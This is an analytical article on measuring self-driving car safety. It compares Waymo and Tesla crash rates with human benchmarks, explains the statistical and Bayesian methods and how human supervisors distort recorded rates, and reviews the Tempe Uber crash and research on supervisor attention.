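| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.555 | 2 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 (0.99–1.64) | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is almost meaningless because it rests on only two Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. One crash fewer would have put Waymo's crash rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above.

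The combined human rate of 4.06 weights each city by how much people drive there, but more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix. Reweighting the human rates to Waymo's mix of cities gives 3.84 and changes the reduction from 68% to 67%, so the mismatch happens to make little difference here.

Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, but the interval for that comparison just includes no difference. There were only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo is better or worse than people at avoiding them.

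The study is a preprint that the researchers have submitted to a journal. Its data end in 2024, so they describe earlier software and a smaller service. The human mileage isn't broken down by weather or time of day. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes were on wet roads, but calculating a crash rate for rain would also require the number of wet miles the cars drove. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to other companies.

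### Waymo's own figures

Over 80% of the driverless miles on Waymo's safety page were driven after the IIHS data ended. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 82% below the human rate of 3.77. Waymo's estimate is based on roughly 182 crashes, so its uncertainty interval is narrow, at about 0.58 to 0.78.

An earlier estimate, based on fewer miles, was less precise. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the 7.1 million driverless miles that Waymo had completed by October 2023. That rate came from only about three crashes, so the interval ran from roughly 0.1 to 1.2. The later rate of 0.67 falls within that interval, so the rise isn't evidence that the cars have become more dangerous.

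One of Waymo's two main corrections to the human rate accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.56 to 3.77. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may vary between cities.

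The other correction is for location. Within a city, people crash more often in dense districts, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. It can't do the same for time of day, because the public traffic data are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so the benchmark may be too low or too high, depending on how much of Waymo's driving happens then.

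The two rates also have to count the same thing. If two human drivers crash into each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company's rate counts each of its cars that crashes, so 3.3 is the right benchmark. Compared with 1.9, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look more than 70% worse.

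The IIHS study and Waymo's page report similar reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, but very different crash rates. The IIHS study gives rates of 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's page gives 0.67 and 3.77. IIHS leaves out injuries that a person probably wouldn't have reported, whereas Waymo counts every alleged injury and raises the human rate to match. Either method is reasonable as long as both rates come from it. Combining Waymo's rate from IIHS with the human rate from Waymo's page would give a reduction of 93%, and the opposite combination would give 55%.

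In San Francisco, the result depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. IIHS used drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco. IIHS puts the human drivers' injury rate at 1.27 per million miles, compared with 6.71 on Waymo's page. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining difference probably arises because Waymo's human rate focuses on the dense streets where its cars drive. The IIHS figure of 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco may therefore understate the reduction.

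### What critics say about the comparison

The evidence suggests that automatic emergency braking explains only a small part of the 82% reduction in Waymo's June figures. Some critics, cited by the news site Infobae, argue that it explains most of the reduction, because Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. According to Waymo, however, emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these are only about a quarter of all crashes, so it would reduce the total by roughly an eighth. The age of the cars also explains little. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million Waymo miles, found 90% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than for human-driven cars in general.

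Critics are right that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so Waymo's result doesn't show that its cars crash less often than sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for those drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As Teoh and colleagues point out, crashing less often than the average driver doesn't make a car safe in any absolute sense.

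Another possible bias is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also 82% below the human rate. Empty cars may therefore explain a little of the reduction in injuries, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

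Koopman objects that safety dashboards can serve as public relations, playing down rare cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo does count crashes in which another driver hits one of its cars stopped in the road, but none of these figures include traffic jams without a collision. Quartz (2026) also reports the caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Both points are fair criticisms of using an injury rate to sum up a whole service, but neither makes the injury rate wrong.

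Outside researchers can check Waymo's crash counts against the federal reports, but the mileage comes only from Waymo. The IIHS analysis agrees with Waymo's but uses the same mileage, so the two are not fully independent, and a large error in the mileage would affect both.

### Starting from what an assessor already believes

The calculations so far use only crashes and miles. Before a responsible company puts a driverless car on the road, it already has some reason to think the car is safe, such as simulations or checks on its emergency systems. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible crash rate, and updates it with the driving record. But few people can honestly specify a complete prior, and with few or no crashes, the answer may depend heavily on details the assessor made up.

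An assessor using Conservative Bayesian Inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to self-driving cars, has to state only a few beliefs. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that a car meets its developer's target of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The assessor is also certain that no car can have a rate below one death per 10¹⁵ miles, since even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre. Countless priors fit these two beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

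If there have been no deaths, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target, the worst rate that still meets it, and the other 10% just above the rate the company wants to rule out, here the human rate. An unsafe car is hardest to detect when it is barely worse than that rate, because it then causes the fewest deaths.

The odds that the car is safe are then 9 to 1 before it has driven a mile. After *n* miles without a death, they are

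9 × e^((*p* − ε)*n*) to 1

where *p* is the human death rate per mile and ε is the target. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which the car reaches after 69 million miles, about a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the car needs 476 million miles.

The 95% has a different meaning in each approach. RAND's figure means that a car with a death rate above the human one would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, given the assessor's beliefs. Lorenzo Strigini, one of the Bayesian method's developers, conceded in a message quoted by Jones that confidence after a safe record "depends heavily" on the confidence before it. An assessor who can't justify the 90% shouldn't claim the saving of 206 million miles.

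Under this method, with the same starting beliefs, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior now gives the safe car a rate of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is far more probable if the car is unsafe. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim of a lower death rate than the original target, because the assessor has stated no belief that the car is likely to be better than that.

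### Why the car and its surroundings have to stay the same

Each of these methods assumes a constant crash rate, but the Poisson interval can still be valid when the rate varies by road. If crashes on quiet streets and on busy ones both follow a Poisson distribution, so does their total, and the interval is valid for the average rate over the mix of roads the fleet drove, though not for a different mix. Clustered crashes are a bigger problem. A faulty update sent to every car could cause several crashes in one day, and the interval would then be too narrow.

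Waymo's software changes over time, but the company combines all its releases in one crash rate. It argues that splitting the record would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway. In the IIHS data, for example, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but with only 16 crashes in 2023, the drop could easily be due to chance.

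A combined rate can also hide the fact that a new release is worse. Suppose a release doubled Waymo's injury crash rate over the release's first 10 million miles. The cars would have about 13 injury crashes instead of 7, and the overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.70, well inside its interval. If Waymo counted that release separately, 13 crashes in 10 million miles would give an interval of 0.69 to 2.22. The lower end is barely above 0.67, so Waymo could only just tell that the new software was worse.

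## How a human supervisor changes the recorded crash rate

Self-driving systems have covered far more miles with a person watching than without one. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that Tesla owners had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with FSD (Supervised). That is about 30 times Waymo's driverless total. Over so many miles, chance affects the recorded crash rate much less. But a supervised record leaves out the crashes the supervisor prevented, and it may include some the supervisor caused.

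### One equation with three unknowns

The supervised crash rate is

*s* = *m*(1 − *p*) + *h*

where *m* is the machine-alone crash rate, *p* is the prevention probability (the probability that the supervisor prevents a crash the machine alone would have had) and *h* is the rate of crashes that the human causes. A supervisor causes a crash by, for example, swerving into the next lane when the system would have driven on safely.

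Suppose a record shows 0.30 crashes per million miles, and we somehow know that supervisors caused 0.05 of them. Very different machines could have produced it:

| Machine-alone crash rate | Prevention probability | Crashes the supervisor misses | Crashes the human causes | Supervised crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 99% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

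More driving doesn't help, because it only makes the 0.30 more precise. Since *p* can't be below zero, the machine alone would have at least 0.25 crashes per million miles. But the record doesn't set a maximum, and when supervisors are very good, a small error in *p* greatly changes the estimate of *m*. Raising *p* from 98% to 99% doubles the estimate from 12.5 to 25.

Trends in the recorded rate are just as ambiguous. If a software update cuts the machine-alone rate from 5 to 2.5, but drivers relax and *p* falls from 95% to 90%, the recorded rate stays the same. A better camera for catching inattentive drivers could lower the recorded rate with no change in the driving software.

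A crash rate recorded with a safety driver may reveal little about how safe the car would be alone. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that, in San Francisco, test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as Uber drivers. Without their safety drivers, the test cars might have crashed no more often, or they might have crashed ten times as often.

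We have some evidence that Tesla's drivers prevent crashes. In Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, two former employees describe clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks and the driver took over at the last second. Reuters didn't see the clips, and a few anecdotes aren't enough to estimate *p*. But if the accounts are accurate, a crash record would leave these events out.

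### Supervisors who are better in some conditions than others

In the earlier worked example, the supervisor prevented 95% of crashes in both conditions. Suppose instead that the supervisor prevents 99% in ordinary conditions but only 80% in heavy rain at night, where hazards appear with less warning. The supervised rates are then 0.02 crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions (1% of 2) and 60 in the rare one (20% of 300). If the supervisor causes no crashes, the overall rates are:

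- Supervised, test mix: 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 60 = 0.62
- Supervised, target mix: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 60 = 6.02

| Crashes per million miles | Test mix | Target mix |
|---|---|---|
| With a supervisor | 0.62 | 6.02 |
| Machine alone | 4.98 | 31.8 |
| Effect of removing the supervisor | × 8.0 | × 5.3 |

Removing the supervisor multiplies the risk by 8.0 in testing but by only 5.3 in the target mix, even though the machine and the supervisor are the same in both columns. A company that applied the factor of 8.0 from testing to the target mix would predict 48 crashes per million miles without a supervisor, instead of the correct 31.8.

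That error is at least on the cautious side. If bad weather made the supervisor more alert, the supervisor might instead prevent 80% of crashes in ordinary conditions and 99% in the rare one. The factor would then be 11.7 in the test mix and 48 in the target mix. Using the test factor in the target conditions would give 7.7 crashes per million miles, about a quarter of the true rate. An assessor therefore has to correct for the supervisor separately in each condition before reweighting.

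A new software release can also change the prevention probability. Zhao and colleagues write that when a car's main software changes substantially, or the car moves to another country, the probability of failures that an automatic backup system catches and the probability of those it misses both change. Similarly, if an update removes the slow, obvious mistakes and leaves the sudden ones, a human supervisor will catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

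### What an early takeover hides

Logs of supervised driving reveal least about the system in the hardest conditions, because the supervisor may take over before the system makes a mistake. When a driver brakes because the car has failed to slow for a pedestrian, the log records the failure, and engineers can replay it to estimate what would have happened without the driver. But when a driver sees a bank of fog ahead and takes the wheel early, the log contains no crash or mistake, and engineers can't learn from it how the system would have driven in the fog.

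Tesla's tests in Europe show how much can depend on these interventions. Between June and November 2025, its trained drivers took FSD (Supervised) along fixed routes in six cities, through about 233,000 encounters with junctions, crosswalks, roundabouts and similar features. An encounter counted as a failure if the driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or within the law. About 2,270 encounters (1%) failed, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events. These results don't show how many crashes the drivers prevented. If one failure in 100 would have ended in a crash, the software alone would have had about 23 crashes on those routes, but it would have had none if the drivers were only preventing harmless traffic offences.

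Tesla also reports about a million miles of wider testing in Europe without a collision that it attributes to FSD. But its trained operators drove nearly 2 million miles by hand in the same programme without a collision, so their care may account for much of the clean record.

Tesla's best answer is that it trains these operators to intervene as little as possible, so their data come closer to the software's own performance. It points to automatic emergency braking, which activates when a crash is imminent. On three of four types of European road, this braking activated 70% to 97% less often per mile with FSD than under manual driving. On local streets, the fourth type, it activated slightly more often with FSD, at 683 times per million miles compared with 654 under manual driving. Tesla attributes this to a small sample of 37 activations and a mixture of software versions.

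In North America, where ordinary owners supervise, the rate on local streets was 84% lower with FSD. The contrast with Europe could arise because owners take over early or because the software handles American streets better. The European data are still better evidence about the software than an owner's record, although the operators intervened when they thought it necessary.

### Which miles drivers leave to the system

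An early takeover also changes which miles are in the record. In the worked example, a million test miles include 10,000 in heavy rain at night. If drivers take over for 9,000 of those, the system drives only 1,000, and the machine-alone rate over its remaining miles is 2.3 crashes per million instead of 4.98. This selection effect would lower the recorded rate even if the supervisor never prevented a crash while the system was driving.

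Owners use FSD disproportionately on highways. In Tesla's North American data for 2025, highways made up 63% of miles with FSD but 46% of miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Major collisions, meaning those that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, were 61% less frequent with FSD, at 0.20 per million miles compared with 0.51. Reweighting the FSD data to match the manual mix of roads raises the FSD rate to 0.26 and shrinks the reduction to 48%. The difference in road types therefore accounts for about a fifth of the apparent reduction.

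The non-highway share of FSD miles also rose over time, from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). At the 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise the overall rate of major collisions by about 7%. More city driving may therefore explain some of the fall in miles per collision that Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, presents as deterioration.

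Reweighting by road type can't correct for drivers' choices about when to use FSD on the same type of road. Suppose the hardest tenth of the miles on each type accounts for half of the crashes. If drivers always switched FSD off for those miles, its recorded crash rate would fall by 44%, even if the software were no safer than a person. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes FSD switch off and is also dangerous for human drivers.

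Tesla argues that road type is a meaningful proxy for difficulty because it correlates with speed, traffic patterns and the number of junctions. But the company describes its results as associations, not causal estimates. Hidden selection would have to be strong to explain a 48% reduction by itself, but the data don't rule that out.

### Which cars and drivers Tesla compares with

Tesla's best-known safety figures instead use an estimated average for all American vehicles as the baseline. In November 2025, Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions, seven times fewer minor collisions and five times fewer off-highway collisions, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Tesla attached the condition "under your active supervision" to the claim.

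To estimate that average for major collisions, Tesla used federal data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Tesla says these are the closest match in severity to its own major collisions, since most crashes in the broader police data involve only property damage. But a car can need towing without an airbag going off. According to Reuters' analysis, this mismatch inflated Tesla's claimed level of safety about threefold. The same federal data included airbag crashes, which Tesla could have used instead. Dividing the claimed sevenfold difference by three gives about 2.3.

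The average American car is also more than 12 years old and lacks many safety features that are now common. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called it misleading marketing. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions. It had also presented its self-published safety figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to a later Reuters review (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*).

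Tesla acknowledges limitations in its national estimate and says the most valid comparison is with its own manually driven cars. That comparison is much better because similar cars record both sets of crashes by the same definition. Koopman calculates that it reduces the apparent highway benefit from 5.9-fold to 1.8-fold, with a major collision every 8.9 million miles using FSD and every 5 million miles under manual driving with active safety features.

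The drivers may still differ. Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may be older, more careful or more likely to live where the roads are good. He also says that some severe crashes destroy the equipment that would have reported them to Tesla. These unreported crashes are a serious problem for a comparison with national data, but a smaller one for a comparison within Tesla's fleet, where they can be missing from both groups.

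Outsiders have struggled to check Tesla's manual baseline before. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2023) examined retroactively revised figures in Tesla's reports from 2018 to 2023 on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system. Tesla had merged manual driving with and without active safety features into one category. The merged crash rate was close to or above the old rate without those features, even though emergency braking switches on by default at the start of every drive.

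For the quarters that Goodall could compare, Autopilot's average crash rate was 62% below the revised manual rate but only 45% below the old manual rate with active safety features. Goodall couldn't determine the reason. Tesla's newer figures again separate manual driving with active safety features from manual driving without them. Tesla says it checked the data in its European dossier with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, over several months.

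### Who had the crash after a takeover

Suppose FSD drifts towards a barrier, the driver takes the wheel, and the car hits the barrier anyway. Tesla counts this as an FSD crash if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. The company says the rule allows for the time a driver needs to notice a hazard and take control. The rule is fairer than counting only crashes in which FSD was still on at impact, but it sometimes attributes a driver's mistake to the system.

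Koopman objects that drivers can need longer than five seconds to deal with an unexpected danger, and notes that NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of the system being in use. If FSD leaves a car in a bad position and the car crashes eight seconds after the driver takes over, Tesla counts it as a manual crash. This lowers the FSD crash rate and slightly raises the rate it is compared with.

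In its 2025 data, Tesla attributes 382 major collisions to FSD and 12,668 to manual driving with active safety features. Tesla would have to reclassify about 340 of those manual collisions as FSD collisions to remove the 48% reduction. It seems unlikely that nearly as many crashes happened just outside the five-second window as inside it, but outsiders can't count them. A longer window would also include more crashes that have nothing to do with the system.

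The same problem arises when someone drives a robotaxi remotely. Motorhead found five reports of Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving, although Tesla had reported the automated system as engaged in all five. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took control. In the equation, these crashes belong to *h* because a person was driving. But they also belong in any estimate of the service's overall risk, since the software's failure to continue led the operator to take control.

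Suppose the 48% reduction had none of these problems and the human-caused crashes were few enough to ignore. The software alone would then be safer than manual driving only if drivers prevented fewer than 48% of its crashes. If they prevented exactly 48%, the software alone would be as dangerous as a manually driven Tesla. If they prevented 90%, it would have about five times as many major collisions as manual driving on the same mix of roads.

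### Did Tesla's Austin robotaxis crash four times as often as people?

Early in 2026, several outlets reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were crashing four times as often as human drivers. One was Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver*, which drew on calculations by the news site Electrek. Tesla had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety report, the average driver goes about four times as far, 229,000 miles, between minor collisions.

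The two figures count different things. In its European dossier, Tesla defines a minor collision as one that changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) without setting off an airbag. Companies have to report much gentler contacts to NHTSA. Fortune (2026) lists five crashes from December and January. One robotaxi hit a fixed object at 17 mph, one collided with a heavy truck at 4 mph, two backed into objects at 1 and 2 mph, and one was stationary when it and a bus collided. The two backing crashes were almost certainly too slow to count as minor collisions by Tesla's definition.

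Low-speed crashes can still cause injuries. Tesla first reported one crash from July 2025 as property damage only, then added in December that it had caused a minor injury and a hospital visit, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Reports 14 Robotaxi Crashes in Texas Pilot*. Jalopnik describes it as an alleged 2 mph impact with an SUV. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* confirmed from the federal data that two of the 14 crashes caused minor injuries.

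Some articles used a different benchmark, one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate look almost nine times that of human drivers. Electrek had made the same comparison with an earlier count of nine crashes. But that benchmark appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. The comparable human rate is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or one every 300,000 miles.

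The mileage is uncertain too. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) put the fleet's total at roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, while Fortune (2026) gave about 700,000 paid miles through November. With nine crashes reported by then, the rate is one crash every 55,000 miles using the first figure, or one every 78,000 using the second.

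A fairer test would count only police-reportable crashes. Tesla redacts too much of its reports for outsiders to judge each crash as IIHS did, but they can apply the IIHS finding that 22% of reported incidents were police-reportable. For Tesla's 14 incidents, that gives about three crashes, or 3.9 per million miles, almost the same as the IIHS human rate of 4.06. With only three crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 11 per million miles.

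The borrowed share of police-reportable crashes may be wrong for Tesla. If only the two injury crashes were police-reportable, Tesla's rate would be 2.5 per million miles, about 40% below the human rate. If all 14 crashes were, it would be 17.5, or 4.3 times the human rate. The published data therefore don't show that the robotaxis crashed four times as often as people, or that they were as safe as people.

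A comparison with Waymo gives more reason for concern. Without IIHS's severity filter, Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 crashes per million miles, while Tesla's cars with monitors had 17.5. But IIHS excluded incidents off public roads, and at least three of Tesla's crashes were in parking lots. Without those three, Tesla's rate is about 13.8, with an interval of 6.9 to 24.6. Tesla's cars appear to have had more reportable contacts than Waymo's, but the data come from different cities and periods, and the lower end of Tesla's interval is below Waymo's rate.

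All of these rates were recorded with a human monitor in the car. The monitors usually sat in the front passenger seat, and Electrek says they kept a finger on a kill switch but gives no data on how often they prevented a crash. If they neither prevented nor caused any crashes, the estimate of 3.9 police-reportable crashes per million miles would also apply to the machine alone. If they caused none but prevented half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, the rate for the machine alone would be 7.7, and if they prevented 90%, it would be 39.

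Tesla has since run enough cars without monitors to allow a rough comparison. Motorhead's reading of the federal data gives 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, or about 12 per million miles. One crash put someone in hospital, although Tesla's figures to 18 October show no injuries. If Motorhead is right about the injury, the upper limit calculated earlier for Tesla's driverless injury crashes rises from 0.97 to about 1.5 per million miles, which is still below Tesla's estimate of 2.9 for human drivers.

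The cars had 12 crash reports per million miles without monitors and 17.5 with them. The monitors may have caused more crashes than they prevented, but the driverless miles also came later, with newer software and on a different mix of streets. To isolate the monitors' effect, Tesla would have to publish crashes, miles and interventions for the same software on the same streets, with and without a monitor.

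## How reliably people supervise a self-driving car

An assessor needs the prevention probability to calculate the machine-alone crash rate from the supervised rate. Most studies instead measure something close to it, such as how fast people take over after an alarm or how often they look away from the road. The results vary widely between people and situations, and supervisors probably become less reliable as the machine improves.

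### Four steps in a few seconds

To prevent a crash, a supervisor has to notice the hazard, understand that the car isn't dealing with it, decide what to do and then do it. The rescue succeeds only if

*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* ≤ *T*

where *n*, *u*, *d* and *a* are the seconds spent on the four steps, and *T* is the time from when the hazard becomes visible until the collision. The last step, *a*, includes the time the car needs to slow down or swerve.

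The second step, judging whether the car will respond, hardly exists in ordinary driving, because a driver who sees a pedestrian step out will brake. A supervisor's natural way to find out whether the car is about to brake is to wait, which uses up time needed for braking.

| Step | Example of a failure | What cabin video and control data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The supervisor is reading a message. | Eyes off the road, and no braking or steering until too late |
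| Understanding | The supervisor sees the pedestrian but assumes the car will stop. | Eyes on the road, but no response or a late one |
| Deciding | The supervisor hesitates between braking and swerving. | A foot or hand moves to the controls, then pauses or changes course |
| Acting | The supervisor brakes too gently or steers too far. | A prompt response, followed by a collision anyway |

All four may look the same in a crash database, as a collision with the system on or just disengaged, but they need different remedies. A camera that detects closed eyes can help with noticing, but it doesn't help a driver who watches the road and trusts the car too much.

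### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash. The car's software is long out of date, but few supervised crashes have such a detailed public record.

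According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was approaching at 45 mph when its sensors detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to then delay emergency braking for one second, partly so that the test driver could take over.

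The test driver was looking down at a television show streaming on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Even a driver who first saw the woman when leaving a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, could have stopped in time by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds. The test driver noticed the woman too late to complete the other steps.

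Inexperience doesn't explain the driver's inattention. She had completed a three-week training course, covered the same route 73 times with the system driving, and recently received a performance award. Yet she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough to travel a third of a mile at 45 mph. There was no crash that time, so anyone judging supervision by crash records would count that stretch as successfully supervised.

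Uber had also made the car more dependent on its human supervisor by switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and found that the emergency braking would have avoided a collision in 17.

### Why watching is harder than driving

The NTSB attributed the test driver's distraction to automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works. The best-known explanation of why people are bad at such monitoring comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper mainly about industrial plants. It argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest. People must then watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs, and automation makes them worse at both.

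Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching something closely for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and operators need them most when something unusual has gone wrong. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the machine is doing. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up that picture. The supervisor of a car may have only a few seconds. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that people checked the speedometer less often while the car drove itself than while driving or taking over, so they may not know even the car's speed when they need to take over.

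Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, might require the most operator training. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds.

The half-hour limit probably doesn't apply directly to cars. A road is more interesting to watch than a dial that never moves, and most owners still drive by hand some of the time, which helps maintain their skills. But the general problem does seem to apply to cars. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation and shipping, and research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies remained.

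### How long people take to respond

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles about drivers taking control from an automated car. One analysis it cites covered 520 cases from the research literature and found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Another covered 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers and found an average of 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that simulator results, which make up much of this literature, can differ substantially from those on the road.

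These times run from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. The supervisor of a driver-assistance system often gets no request and has to notice the problem unaided. The figures leave out that step, which failed in Tempe. They also leave out the time the car takes to respond to the driver.

The spread of response times matters more than the average, because a few slow responses can account for most of the crashes. In one simulator experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic, with standard deviations of 0.97 and 1.17. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for data with a long tail of high values, about 2% of the drivers would need more than five seconds in light traffic, compared with 11% in dense traffic. That share rises almost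 fivefold while the average rises by 36%.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, provide better evidence about everyday supervision. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, with video and data from the controls. After removing turns, lane changes and planned stops, they had 6,206 left to analyse. In 65.6% of cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off, though usually by only a fraction of a second.

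The danger often continued after the driver switched the system off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before.

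The drivers may still have responded well. If a car is closing at 10 metres per second on a vehicle 40 metres ahead, the time to collision is four seconds. It keeps falling until the car is slowing by more than 2.5 metres per second every second, relative to the vehicle ahead. Drivers need time to press the brake, and the brakes need time to slow the car that quickly. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds. An assessor should therefore judge a rescue by what happens after the takeover rather than by the takeover itself.

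Their data can't give the probability that a driver will prevent a crash, because they include only takeovers that happened and omit cases where the driver never noticed the hazard.

### What weeks of use do to attention

Several studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab followed drivers for about a month as they got used to driver assistance. The systems in those cars are now outdated, but the results show how people adapt.

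The earliest of these studies had 20 volunteers, according to Fleet Management Weekly's *Drivers Let Their Focus Slip as They Get Used to Partial Automation*. Drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. By then, they were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

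IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo for four weeks, in three groups with different software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the partial automation system on than with it off. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, and the third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

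In the other study, 14 people who were new to driver assistance drove a 2020 Tesla for just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car measured attention by the turning force on the steering wheel, and it issued 3,858 warnings. Drivers responded in about three seconds on average, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first and fourth weeks, first warnings became 26% more frequent per mile and escalations 64% less frequent. Drivers had learned to silence the warning with a quick nudge of the wheel, and they looked away from the road more than before around the time of the warnings. Bainbridge had described something similar in industry. Managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but the operators wrote down numbers without noticing what they were.

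Cameras that track the driver's eyes or head are harder to fool than sensors that respond to a nudge of the steering wheel, but they can fail too. In 2026, the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes in which Ford cars driving hands-free hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away, according to CNN (2026). The driver monitoring had failed to detect glances away from the road. One of the drivers was also drunk and using a phone. The NTSB called for better detection of distraction and for changes to Ford's system.

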